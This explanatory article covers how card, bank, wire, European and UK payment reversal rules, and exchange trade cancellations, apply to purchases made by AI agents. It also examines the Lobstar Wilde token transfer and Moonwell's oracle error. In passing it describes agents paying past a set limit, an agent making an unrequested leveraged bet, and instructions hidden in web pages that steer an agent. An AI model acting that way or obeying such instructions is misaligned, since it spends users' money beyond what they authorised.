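A buyer can use this procedure only for what the CFPB's rule defines as billing errors. These include charges by somebody without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card. This wording matters to anyone who lets an AI agent shop with the card. Billing errors also include arithmetic errors by the issuer, and charges for goods that the buyer refused or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. The official examples of the last kind are the wrong quantity, late delivery and delivery to the wrong place. A complaint about the quality of goods that the buyer has accepted is not a billing error, though the buyer may have other rights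 against the shop or the issuer.

Mastercard sorts its chargebacks into fraud, missing authorisation, point-of-sale errors and cardholder disputes. Point-of-sale errors include double charges and amounts that differ from what the buyer agreed to. Cardholder disputes cover counterfeit, defective and undelivered goods, among others. Neither category includes a buyer who ordered the wrong chair from an accurate product page. That buyer has to rely on the shop's returns policy and any right to cancel under local consumer law.

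Even Visa's dispute conditions for wrong account numbers and wrong amounts cover other people's mistakes rather than the payer's. "Incorrect Account Number", which has a 120-day limit, applies when the wrong card was charged, not when the money went to the wrong recipient. "Incorrect Amount" covers wrong totals and transposed digits, and the buyer can recover only the difference. If a shop charges $2,000 for a $200 chair, the buyer can dispute $1,800. But if the buyer mistakenly typed 2,000 into a donation form, the charity's records will show that it charged exactly the amount entered. Visa also excludes payments that a customer pushes from a phone and cases where the merchant had the right to change the amount afterwards.

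Visa lists the kinds of evidence merchants can use to contest a fraud claim on a purchase made without the physical card, such as proof that the buyer has already paid for the same product without complaint, that the order came from a device used in an earlier undisputed purchase, or that a member of the buyer's household placed it. Since October 2024, the list has also included evidence for cryptocurrency purchases, which can be the address of the wallet that received the coins or the transaction's identifier on a public blockchain. Disputes are a particular problem for cryptocurrency sellers because nobody can make the buyer send back the coins.

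Buyers who use a card to fund an account and then spend from the account can lose the card's protection. The CFPB's rule on undelivered goods covers purchases through a payment intermediary only if the card charge happens at the time of the purchase and matches its amount. If a buyer loads $500 onto a payment account on Monday and pays $200 from it on Friday to a seller who never delivers, the rule doesn't apply, because Monday's charge paid for the account balance and the buyer received it. A reversible card payment therefore offers little protection when the later payment from the account is irreversible.

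The procedure also works better for single mistakes than for repeated ones. Visa requires a separate dispute for each transaction, and an arbitration case can combine at most ten disputes, all of the same type and involving the same card and merchant. If a faulty subscription charged a card 100 times, reversing the charges would take 100 disputes and, if the merchant fought them all, at least ten arbitration cases. Many travel and entertainment disputes also have a $25 minimum.

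### Bank transfers in the United States

Most American wages and many household bills go through the automated clearing house, or ACH, a network that exchanges payments between banks in batches. Nacha, the association that writes the network's rules, allows an electricity company to pull money from a customer's account with a debit and an employer to push wages into a worker's account with a credit.

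Consumers have strong protection against unauthorised debits. If a customer signs a statement that a company took money without authorisation, the customer's bank must promptly restore the money. It can then return the debit to the company's bank until the banking day after the 60th calendar day from settlement. A business usually has much less time. Under the existing rules described in Nacha's *Return Efficiencies* (2026), its bank must generally send back an unauthorised debit in time for the opening of the second banking day after settlement. After that, the return needs the agreement of the bank that sent the debit. A business therefore has to check its account every day, rather than once a month as a consumer can.

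A payer who sends $200 to the wrong contractor is in a weaker position. The payer's bank can send a reversal, an entry that takes the money back out of the recipient's account, but it must arrive within five banking days after the original payment settled. Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement* lists the permitted reasons: a duplicate payment, the wrong recipient, the wrong amount, the wrong date, and some payments to employees who have left. The reversal must match the original amount, so if the payer sent $2,000 instead of $200, the bank reverses the full $2,000 and the payer then sends the correct $200.

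Here a payer's own mistake is a recognised ground for reversal, unlike on the card networks. But Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024) warns companies that make such payments that the recipient's bank does not have to process the reversal. The bank can also send it back if the account no longer holds enough money. Banks have reason to be cautious, because a reversal takes money from somebody who may have done nothing wrong. A company that cannot fund its payroll, for example, may not use reversals to take back wages. A consumer has about 60 days to get an improper reversal returned, while a business has two banking days. Nacha can fine serious offenders up to $500,000 for each occurrence.

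After five days the payer's bank can still ask the other bank to return the money. Since October 2024 it has been able to ask for any reason; previously, the written rules mentioned only erroneous and unauthorised payments. The other bank may refuse, according to Nacha's *Risk Management Topics*. Since April 2025 it has had to reply within ten banking days. The bank that asks must also promise to cover any loss the other bank suffers by agreeing, so it may first want its customer to explain in detail what happened.

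Nacha's rules give a little extra help to payers tricked under "false pretenses", which means that someone obtained the payment by lying about who they were, whom they represented or who owned an account. The standard case is an email from a fake supplier with new bank details. The receiving bank may return such a payment on its own initiative, but it doesn't have to, and it normally has only until the second banking day. Payments for shoddy or non-existent goods don't count as false pretenses, so the buyer has to take those up with the seller.

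Two lesser-known rules help with honest mistakes. A bank must return any credit it cannot post to a customer's account, normally by the second banking day, so if a payer mistypes an account number and no such account exists, the money comes back without anyone asking. On a blockchain, the same kind of typing error can destroy the money. The other rule lets a recipient decline a payment. If the wrong contractor declines the $200, the bank must return it within two banking days of being told, unless the account is short of funds or somebody has a legal claim on the money.

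Larger and more urgent payments go by wire. Most of them are governed by Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the US states have adopted. A sender can cancel a payment order if the bank receives the cancellation in time to act on it before accepting the order. After a bank has accepted the order, cancellation requires that bank's agreement, unless the wire system's rules allow cancellation without it. Once the recipient's bank has accepted the order, the order must also have been unauthorised, or have resulted from a mistake that led to a duplicate payment, a payment to somebody with no right to it, or an excessive payment.

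If the recipient's bank agrees to cancel, it can recover the money from the recipient only as far as the law of mistake and restitution allows. In many states, for example, a creditor may keep a mistaken payment if it settles a debt that someone really owed and the creditor neither caused the mistake nor knew of it. The sender who asked for the cancellation must also cover the bank's losses and expenses, including legal fees. If an order names the designer but gives the contractor's account number, the recipient's bank may generally rely on the number unless it knows that the two don't match.

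The two American instant payment systems, the RTP network and the Federal Reserve's FedNow, settle each payment within seconds at any hour, which leaves senders almost no time to change their minds. A sender cannot cancel a payment that has gone through. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, and the recipient's bank decides whether to return it.

### Recalls in Europe and refunds in Britain

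European banks exchange ordinary euro transfers under a common rulebook. The European Payments Council's *SEPA Credit Transfer Scheme Rulebook 2025 Version 1.0* (2024) distinguishes a recall, which a bank can use for a few specified problems, from a weaker request made on the customer's behalf.

The payer's bank can send a recall if it sent a payment twice, if a technical problem produced a faulty payment, or if the original instruction was fraudulent. It has ten banking business days to do so in the first two cases and 13 months in the case of fraud, and it can try only once. The recipient's bank must answer within 15 banking business days. Depending on national law and its contract with the customer, it can either debit the recipient's account at once or must first get permission.

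If the recipient doesn't reply to the bank's question, the bank has to report a refusal and the recall fails. In Mastercard's pre-arbitration stage, by contrast, an acquirer that doesn't respond loses the case. A recall also fails if the recipient's account is closed or doesn't hold enough money. Even when a recall succeeds, the recipient's bank can charge a fee, and the sender can get back less than they sent.

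A payer who entered the wrong account number or the wrong amount normally has to use the weaker procedure. The payer has 13 months to make the request and must give a reason, which the recipient's bank passes on. The payer's bank must warn that the request may fail, because the recipient has to consent. If the recipient refuses, the two banks treat the matter as closed, and the payer can only go to court. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the name and account number match before the customer sends a transfer, which should prevent some of these requests.

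Britain does more than most countries for people who are tricked into making a payment. In October 2024 its Payment Systems Regulator began requiring banks to refund victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal persuades people to send the money themselves. The scheme launched with a maximum of £85,000 per claim. It covers consumers, very small businesses and small charities that pay from one UK account to another, and they can claim up to 13 months after the last payment. The payer's bank normally has five business days to refund them, though it can pause this deadline to gather information. It can deduct up to £100, and it recovers half of the refund from the bank that received the money.

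A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer for gross negligence but not for ordinary carelessness, and it cannot refuse a customer whose vulnerability made them less able to protect themselves. The scheme is unusual because it covers payments that the payer authorised, and the two banks bear the loss even if the criminal has already emptied the account.

It doesn't cover someone who sends £200 to the wrong contractor by mistake, because nobody deceived the payer. It also doesn't cover a payer who moves pounds to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and then sends coins from there to a fraudster, because the bank payment went to an account the payer controlled.

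The table compares these routes, with the British figures as they stood at the scheme's launch and Visa's as of April 2024.

| Route | Time limit | Grounds | Who decides | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit card | 60 days from the statement for the buyer; 120 days from processing for a Visa issuer disputing an amount | Unauthorised charge, wrong amount, goods not delivered as agreed | Issuer, then the card network | Usually the merchant if the claim succeeds, otherwise the buyer |
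| ACH debit from a consumer | About 60 days from settlement | No valid authorisation, or a debit outside its terms | Consumer's bank | The company that collected the money, through its bank |
| ACH reversal | Five banking days from settlement | Duplicate, wrong recipient, amount or date | Recipient's bank may refuse | Payer, if the money is gone |
| ACH return request | Reply due ten banking days after the request | Any | Recipient's bank | Payer, if the bank refuses |
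| US wire | Before acceptance; later only by agreement or under system rules | After payment: unauthorised, duplicate, wrong recipient, excess amount | Recipient's bank, then the courts | Usually the sender, unless the recipient repays |
| US instant payment | No cancellation after settlement | Any, as a request | Recipient's bank | Usually the payer, if the bank refuses |
| European recall | Ten banking business days; 13 months for fraud | Duplicate, technical fault, fraud | Recipient's bank, often with the recipient | Payer's side, if the recall fails |
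| European request by the payer | 13 months | Any other reason | Recipient | Payer, if the recipient refuses |
| UK reimbursement | 13 months from the last payment | A criminal deceived the payer | Payer's bank | Both banks equally, up to £85,000, less any deduction |

Payers have longer deadlines and firmer rights when they lose money to fraud than when they make a mistake themselves. In the earlier example, the owner learns of the misdirected $200 when the designer asks for the money two weeks later, which is too late for an ACH reversal. The owner's bank can still send a return request in the United States, or a request by the payer in Europe, but both depend on other people's cooperation. If the owner had sent a stablecoin payment to the same contractor, and the contractor had been equally willing to repay it, the owner would have been in much the same position.

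The difference is larger when the recipient is a stranger. A bank can forward a request to someone whose name the payer doesn't know, and a court can often order the bank to reveal the name. The bank may also freeze the money if it suspects a crime. For honest mistakes, these options are probably more useful than the formal right to a reversal, which expires quickly.

### When an exchange cancels a trade

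Unlike a bank or a card network, a stock exchange can cancel, or "bust", a completed trade for both sides at once without the consent of either. Its members have agreed to this in advance. US share trades also settle one business day later, which makes cancelling easier. In the first hour after a mistake, the buyer hasn't received the shares and the seller hasn't received the cash, so the exchange doesn't have to recover either.

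US exchanges use this power only for "clearly erroneous" trades, which they identify mainly by price. A member firm normally has 30 minutes to ask for a review. Officials then compare the trade's price with a reference price, usually that of the previous trade. For a single stock in regular trading hours, the standard guidelines for the price difference are 10% for shares up to $25, 5% for shares above $25 and up to $50, and 3% for more expensive ones. These percentages double outside regular hours.

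Suppose a stock last traded at $40 and a typing error leads somebody to buy it at $43, overpaying by $3 a share, or 7.5%. In regular hours, officials could cancel the trade because the difference exceeds the guideline of 5%, or $2. Before the market opens, the same trade would stand because the guideline is 10%, or $4.

Now suppose the buyer meant to order 100 shares and ordered 10,000, all at about $40. The mistake is much bigger, but the price is normal, so the exchange will not cancel the trade. The buyer can sell the 9,900 unwanted shares, but loses whatever the price has fallen in the meantime, plus the cost of trading.

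The trader's intent doesn't count under the guidelines because a cancellation hurts the other party. Someone who sold at $43 may have used the proceeds to buy a different stock, and if the exchange cancels the sale, the purchase still stands. If intent counted, traders would also be tempted to falsely claim an error whenever the price moved against them. A price test makes that harder, and officials can apply it within minutes.

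US exchanges had no clear threshold for cancelling trades during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes and some shares briefly traded for almost nothing. The exchanges agreed on a cutoff afterwards and cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices. Investors who had sold at prices just above the cutoff were left with heavy losses, while others who had sold for slightly less got their shares back. Regulators then approved more precise rules so that traders would know in advance which trades might be cancelled.

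In August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, installed faulty software that sent a flood of unintended orders. Hardly anyone disputed that the orders were a mistake, but the exchanges cancelled trades in only a few stocks, where the orders had moved the price far enough to qualify. The other trades stood because Knight had bought and sold most of the shares at prices close enough to the market. Knight had to dispose of a huge portfolio at a loss, needed emergency capital from outside investors within days, and merged with a competitor the following year.

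Both events involved automated trading, but the exchanges cancelled trades after the flash crash because the prices were absurd, regardless of who was at fault. Knight had no right to cancel its trades merely because they were unintended.

Since then, exchanges have relied more on prevention. For most shares, price bands now block trades too far from the average price over the previous five minutes, with a standard width of 5% for the shares of large companies. The bands would usually block a purchase at $43 when the stock is trading at $40. Under the rules in force since October 2022, exchanges generally don't review trades made in regular hours while the bands are working. A trade within the bands therefore normally stands, so a trader who makes a mistake at a plausible price is even less likely to get it cancelled than Knight was.

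## Whether existing protections cover an AI agent's mistake

The rules for cards, banks and exchanges mostly help payers whom someone else has wronged. An AI agent can buy the wrong thing without anyone else being at fault, as when the bank pays the business the agent chose and the business supplies what it advertised.

Suppose an American user gives an agent a payment card and asks it to book a hotel room in Portland, Maine, for under $250. The agent books a non-refundable room for $230 in Portland, Oregon. The hotel's page was accurate, and the room will be ready on the night. The user's chance of getting the $230 back depends partly on whether the card was debit or credit.

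### Debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E limits how much a consumer can lose to an "unauthorized" transfer. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* define this as a transfer that someone other than the consumer started without actual authority and that brought the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person the consumer gave the card or login to, unless the consumer has told the bank that the person is no longer authorized. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* adds that if such a person exceeds their authority, the consumer is "fully liable".

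The comment's examples are a family member and a co-worker. It doesn't mention software, but that probably doesn't help the user. If the company that runs the agent counts as the person who received the card, the exclusion applies. If the agent is only a tool, like a web browser, the user started the transfer, so it wasn't unauthorised. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, says this question is largely settled between users and their banks, and that a user who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what follows. If the agent had ignored the limit and paid $290, the user would still be liable. Telling the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments protects the user only from later ones.

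Regulation E also requires banks to correct "errors", which include "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorised ones. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warns that this rule may unwittingly leave banks to pay for agents' mistakes. The argument seems weak for the Portland booking, because the bank sent the right amount to the business named in the instruction. If a purchase were "incorrect" whenever it differed from the customer's wishes, the comment about people who exceed their authority would also have little effect, because a customer could describe a co-worker's overspending as an incorrect transfer.

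The user has a better case if a criminal caused the mistake. The CFPB treats a transfer as unauthorised when a fraudster hacks a consumer's phone and pays from its mobile wallet, even though the consumer willingly gave the wallet's provider the card details. Carelessness by the consumer doesn't increase their liability. An attack through instructions hidden in a web page is less clear, because the consumer did give the card to the agent that paid.

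### Credit cards

Under Regulation Z, the federal rule for credit cards, apparent authority to use the card is enough to make a charge authorized. State law decides when apparent authority exists, which is roughly when the cardholder's conduct leads others to reasonably believe that someone may act on the cardholder's behalf. Goodwin thinks this standard arguably covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions. A hotel that receives a valid card number and an ordinary booking has little reason to doubt them.

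The user could instead claim that they didn't accept the room, or that the hotel didn't deliver it as agreed. Goodwin sees this as a more promising way to back out of an agent's purchase. But the Oregon booking fits the text of the rule no better than the earlier example of the wrong chair, because the hotel offered exactly the room the agent booked. The CFPB's rule also refers to acceptance by "the consumer's designee", and a hotel might argue that this includes the agent.

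The user may still win the dispute. Goodwin expects some customers who simply dislike an agent's choice to present it as a failure of delivery, and a small hotel may decide that $230 isn't worth contesting. Large merchants can pass the risk of such disputes by contract to the company that provides the agent, but smaller ones usually lack the bargaining power. Paying by credit card therefore does raise the recovery fraction, but partly because buyers win disputes they should lose.

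### Undoing the contract

The customer may instead be able to undo the contract with the hotel. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 states have enacted, lets an individual avoid the effects of some mistakes made in automated transactions. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the example of an agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. It reads section 10(2) of the Act as allowing the customer to reverse the purchase if the agent's provider offered no way to prevent or correct the error. No contract can remove this right, even through a disclaimer in the provider's terms.

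The section's wording makes that reading less certain. It covers an error that an individual makes while dealing with another person's electronic agent, such as typing 100 instead of 1 on a shop's website. In the Portland case, the user typed the right city, and their own agent made the error on the hotel's website. To apply the section, a court would have to treat the agent's error as the user's, or treat the agent as its provider's and extend the section to the agent's own errors. Stern and Greenwood themselves describe the implications as complex and largely untested.

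The user would also have to notify the hotel promptly and must not have benefited from the room. If the hotel's website displayed "Portland, Oregon, $230, non-refundable" and asked for confirmation, it probably gave the agent the required chance to correct the error. A successful claim would cancel the contract without reversing the payment, so the user would get the money back only if the hotel sent it.

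The older law of mistake can also release one party from a contract if, among other conditions, the other party knew or had reason to know of the mistake. Stern and Greenwood imagine an agent that books a hotel in Paris, France, and leaves a note that the guest is coming for a conference in Paris, Texas, but few agents will leave such clear evidence of a mistake.

### Claims against the agent's provider

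The only party left for the user to pursue is the company that supplied the agent. Goodwin regards that company's liability as the real open question, which courts will have to decide case by case from what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. The Portland case is relatively easy because the user named the state. Goodwin gives a harder example, in which an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The user never mentioned the length of the layover, though any human travel agent would have considered it.

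Even a good claim may not be worth pursuing. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms of service, found that OpenAI, PayPal and Coinbase, among others, require customers to arbitrate disputes individually and prohibit class actions. Few people will go through arbitration to recover $230. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, reports a similar argument from a group of researchers. In the article's example, an agent told to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars instead makes a leveraged bet and loses the money, which nobody is currently required to repay.

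Regulators have shown interest in changing this but haven't yet done so. At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). In September, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that businesses using agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, as PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports. His warning would apply more clearly to a hotel whose booking agent misleads a guest than to a guest whose agent misreads the hotel's page.

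Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) found no law in force in the United States, the European Union or Britain that was written for purchases by AI agents. Chargeflow has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells dispute services to merchants, but the Consumer Bankers Association also wrote in January 2026 that it was uncertain how the existing rules apply to agents' payments. The association's members would benefit from Goodwin's reading of Regulation E, so its doubts suggest that "largely settled" may be a little too strong. No court seems to have tested that reading, and lawyers who spoke to Law360 expect litigation.

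### American Express's promise to cover agent errors

The law sets a minimum, and a card company can choose to refund more. On 14 April 2026 American Express announced that it would protect customers from charges caused by errors of registered AI agents. The published outline of the terms, in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, sets several conditions:

- The customer must have an eligible US credit card issued by American Express.
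- The agent must be registered with the company and use its developer kit.
- The agent must have sent American Express a "purchase intent", a record of what the customer wanted, which the customer has authenticated.
- The purchase must deviate from that intent.
- The customer must first have tried to return the purchase to the merchant, where that is possible.

An eligible customer would get back the full price and other reasonable charges that resulted directly from the error. For the Portland booking, that could mean the whole $230 if the recorded intent included the state.

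American Express may reject claims where the intent is subjective or impossible to verify, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. Tearsheet's *Micro Case Study* illustrates the protection with a user who asks for a "quiet hotel room under $250" and gets one beside a busy street. That example may well fall outside the terms, because "quiet" is closer to "really nice" than to a price or a city. To be protected, a user would have to ask for something a claims department can check, such as a room that doesn't face the street.

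The protection does not appear to be in force yet. According to the outline, it will apply "in the future" and full terms will follow. In October, Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026) still described the system for checking customers' intent as under development. The first product to use the developer kit, OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, began accepting American Express cards in November. *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that these purchases keep the card's benefits and protections, but doesn't mention the new protection for agent errors.

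ChatGPT Wallet also reduces the need for American Express's promise. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), the user reviews the items and the total before each purchase and approves them with a fingerprint or face scan, which creates a record of what the user authorised. A user who reads "Portland, Oregon" on that screen can stop the booking, but approving it without reading weakens their legal position, because the record shows that they consented to the wrong room. If American Express treated the approved cart as the purchase intent, the booking wouldn't count as an agent error. The promise is therefore most valuable for agents that buy without asking each time.

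American Express expects to benefit from paying for these mistakes. In *American Express releases tools to build AI payments* (Kubinec, 2026), Luke Gebb, the company's head of innovation, said that agents will improve and that confident customers will bring more transactions to the network. For example, suppose a card company keeps 2% of each purchase. It would earn $4.60 on a $230 room and could refund one such booking in 50 before the refunds used up its income, leaving aside its other costs. Gebb also conceded that there had probably been as many press releases about agents' purchases as actual transactions, so the promise to cover mistakes is unlikely to have cost much so far, even if it had been in force.

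### Visa, Mastercard and the banks

Visa and Mastercard have concentrated on proving what the user authorised. Goodwin reports that Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it, and keep records of each transaction. Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance for agents, and both networks want users to define more precisely what they are delegating. Companies that follow the rules will probably avoid fines from the networks, but customers can still sue them if an agent exceeds its authority.

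Goodwin doesn't describe any right to a refund for an agent's mistake under either network's rules. Better records may still help some users. If the stored instruction was for Portland, Maine, and the agent booked Portland, Oregon, the user has good evidence against the agent's provider. But the record helps the provider if the user only specified "Portland".

Some banks restrict certain agents. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with card details that customers have given them, as PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports. American Express has told customers that agents that sign in with their credentials may no longer be able to connect, according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). These measures push users toward registered agents and toward payment tokens that replace the real card number. They prevent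 some mistakes but don't make anyone liable for those that still occur.

### The same room paid for from a wallet

Suppose the agent instead pays the Oregon hotel $230 in a stablecoin from a wallet whose keys the user holds. Regulation E doesn't apply, because it covers accounts that a financial institution holds for a consumer. Regulation Z doesn't apply either, because nobody has lent the user any money. Contract law still applies, and any claim under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act or the law of mistake is neither stronger nor weaker than it was with the card. The hotel can still choose to refund the booking.

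For this particular mistake, then, a wallet is not much worse than a debit card. If hotels agree to refund 30% of such bookings when guests ask, to invent a figure, the recovery fraction is 0.3 in both cases and the user loses $161 on average. The difference becomes much larger when somebody other than the agent is at fault:

| What goes wrong | Debit card | Credit card | Self-held wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
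| Agent books the wrong city from an accurate page | Hotel may agree to a refund | The same, or a weak dispute that may succeed | Hotel may agree to a refund |
| Agent pays $290 despite a $250 limit | User is liable | User is probably liable | User loses the money unless the wallet enforces the limit |
| Hotel charges $290 for a $230 room | User can dispute the difference | User can dispute the difference | Hotel can't take more than the wallet signed for |
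| Hotel has no room for the guest | User can dispute the charge under network rules | User can dispute the charge as a billing error | User has to persuade or sue the hotel |
| A thief steals the login or key and spends the money | Bank bears most of the loss if the user reports it in time | Issuer or merchant bears most of the loss | User usually bears the loss |

A wallet held by a company is a less certain case, because the company might count as a financial institution. In January 2025 the CFPB proposed an interpretation of the law that would have reinforced consumers' rights to dispute errors in newer kinds of digital payment, Payments Dive reported. The CFPB withdrew the proposal a few months later.

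A wallet maker or an agent's provider could also copy American Express and refund mistakes from its own funds, even though the original payment is final. It would need a record of what the user wanted and enough income to pay the claims. A company that earns 0.1% on each payment could afford to refund only one in 1,000, while the card company, which keeps 2%, could afford to refund one in 50.

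## Losses caused by agents' own mistakes on blockchains

An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger tokens worth about $450,000, and no company had promised to cover its errors. Its developer, Nik Pash, works at OpenAI. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he gave the agent about $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, to turn into $1 million, and told it to make no mistakes. The agent had an account on X, where it talked to anyone who replied.

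### How Lobstar Wilde sent its whole balance

Soon after the launch, strangers created a token named LOBSTAR. They gave the agent's wallet 5% of the supply and arranged for it to receive a fee on every trade. When people begged for money on X, the agent took to buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sending it to them and posting a sarcastic comment.

Pash, writing as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, traces the accident to a tool name that was too long. The company that served the language model accepted tool names of up to 200 characters, but a longer one somehow got into the agent's conversation. Every new request included the earlier conversation, so the company's servers rejected them all. When a conversation gets too long, OpenClaw, the software that ran the agent, normally prompts the agent to save important facts to disk and then summarises the conversation.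 Both steps need the model, so neither could run, and Pash had to start a new session.

The files on disk survived, including those that described the agent's personality and tools. But the agent had never written down that it owned about 52 million LOBSTAR, so that fact was lost with the old conversation. Pash told it to catch up by reading its past messages. It picked up the habit of giving tokens to beggars by reading them, but it did not learn what was in the wallet.

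On 22 February 2026 an X user called treasure David asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR, checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for the purchase and sent all of it, which *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars* (Chloe, 2026) puts at 52,439,283 tokens. The story about the uncle accounts for only the first $300, which Pash was happy for the agent to give away. The agent sent the rest through its own error, although Chloe presents the request as a social engineering attack.

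### The decimal-error theory

Others blamed a misplaced decimal point. BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) reports that the agent confused 52,439 tokens, worth 4 SOL, with 52.4 million. Chloe attributes a similar suggestion to an X user, who thought the agent might have misread the token's smallest unit. This explanation fits the facts less well than Pash's account, although agents do make such mistakes. The transfer emptied the agent's LOBSTAR holdings, and multiplying a small gift by 1,000 would produce exactly the full balance only by coincidence. The price doesn't quite fit either, because if 52.4 million tokens were worth $441,000, then 52,439 were worth $441, not the $320 that 4 SOL was worth. The 52,439 figure may have come from someone dividing the amount sent by 1,000.

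Pash ran the agent himself, and while anyone can confirm the transfer on the blockchain, they can't confirm his account of the crash or of what the agent was trying to send. A news report on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC mentions speculation that the whole episode was a stunt to promote the token. Pash did benefit from the attention, and the public record can't rule out that he staged the transfer, in which case it wasn't an error.

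Second-hand summaries of the incident introduce errors. Marino and Juels write that the agent meant to tip $100 of SOL and that its mistake raised the price of SOL by 32%. In the fuller accounts, it meant to send about $300 of LOBSTAR, and the price of LOBSTAR rose by 32%. SOL is worth tens of billions of dollars in total, so a 32% jump in its price would have been far more alarming. The agent posted that it had tried to send $4. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, says that the agent misinterpreted the request, but in Pash's account it understood the request and misjudged its balance.

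### What the transfer cost

| Way of measuring | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tokens sent, at the quoted price | About $441,000 |
| Cash the recipient got by selling them within about fifteen minutes | About $40,000 |
| What the agent had paid for nearly all of them | Nothing |
| The same number of tokens at a later quoted price | Almost $550,000 |

Press reports differ on the tokens' value. ForkLog put it at about $250,000, and K99.1FM's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) still used that figure in August.

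LOBSTAR had so few buyers that a large sale drove the price down, and the recipient got only 9% of the quoted value. The agent could not have sold the tokens for $441,000 that afternoon either. $40,000 is therefore a much better estimate of the wallet's loss than $441,000, although selling more slowly might have brought in more.

The wallet also refilled, because people who mocked the agent traded its token and paid it a fee on each trade. SolanaFloor reports about $42 million of trading within 24 hours, and the wallet reportedly held more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend. The fees don't count as recovered money because they came from speculators. The recipient returned nothing, so the recovery fraction for the payment itself was zero. A business whose agent pays the wrong contractor can't expect similar income to cover the loss.

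### Whether a bank or a spending limit would have helped

If the agent had instead held $441,000 in an American bank account and sent all of it through ACH, the batch payment network, when it meant to send $320, Pash's bank might have stopped the payment before it went out. That day, 22 February, was a Sunday, when ACH doesn't settle payments, and Pash heard about the mistake quickly because people on X were tagging him. If the payment had gone out, the bank could still have sent a reversal during the next five banking days, because ACH permits reversals for wrong amounts. Most of the money would probably have come back unless the stranger had quickly withdrawn or transferred it.

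On an instant payment network, the stranger would have had the money within seconds, and Pash's bank could only have asked for it back. A card donation would have been no better, because a card network doesn't correct an amount that the payer entered. The cost of finality in this case therefore ranges from nearly the whole loss to almost nothing, depending on the conventional payment used for comparison.

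The comparison also assumes that somebody would have trusted the agent with $441,000, which Pash never did. He limited his exposure by putting only $50,000 in the wallet. But anyone can send tokens to a blockchain address without the owner's permission, and within days strangers had raised the wallet's quoted value roughly tenfold.

A limit of $500 per transfer would have allowed the usual gifts and stopped this one, provided that the wallet enforced it and could value LOBSTAR correctly. A limit that counted only SOL would have let the transfer through. A reliable dollar limit is hard to set for a token that is a few days old and has few buyers, because the tokens may sell for only a tenth of their quoted price. Pash's retrospective mentions a simpler precaution, which is to check the balance before and after a transaction. Subtracting one from the other would have shown the agent how many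 tokens it had just bought.

### Moonwell's missing multiplication

A week earlier, faulty code written partly with AI had caused a larger loss. Moonwell is a lending service made of smart contracts, where people deposit cryptocurrency as collateral to borrow other cryptocurrency. If a borrower's collateral becomes worth too little relative to the loan, anyone may liquidate it by repaying part of the loan and taking collateral in return. The contracts get their prices from an oracle, a program that supplies outside data to a blockchain.

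One form of collateral was cbETH, a token worth about 1.12 ether. To price it in dollars, the oracle has to multiply 1.12 by the dollar price of ether. An update that went live on 15 February left out the multiplication, so the contracts valued a $2,200 token at $1.12. According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, automated traders began liquidating borrowers within the same block. They could take a whole cbETH by repaying about a dollar of debt, and they took 1,096. A smaller group used the wrong price to borrow cbETH against almost no collateral.

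Moonwell's risk manager noticed the error within four minutes and cut the cbETH borrowing limit to nearly zero. That stopped the second group, but the liquidations continued. Correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days, and nobody could bypass them, according to the official post-mortem quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*. Such delays exist to give people time to spot a bad update, but voters had approved this one with 99.1% in favour, and the delay then held up the correction.

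AI's share of the blame is less clear than the headlines suggested. The faulty update listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author, and the OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) attributes the error to it. Rekt's list of the model's recorded contributions includes tidying, error handling and a test that prices are above zero, which the incorrect price of $1.12 passes. The list doesn't link the model to the missing multiplication. A second AI tool reviewed every changed file, but both it and the human reviewers missed the error. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* notes that the security auditor who first blamed Claude later softened his criticism because a senior developer could have made the same mistake. Moonwell had also suffered two other pricing failures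 in the preceding months.

The case is good evidence that AI-assisted code can be badly wrong even after passing several reviews, though it gives little reason to think a person working alone would have got it right. It also differs from the Lobstar transfer because people, not an agent, put the code into use.

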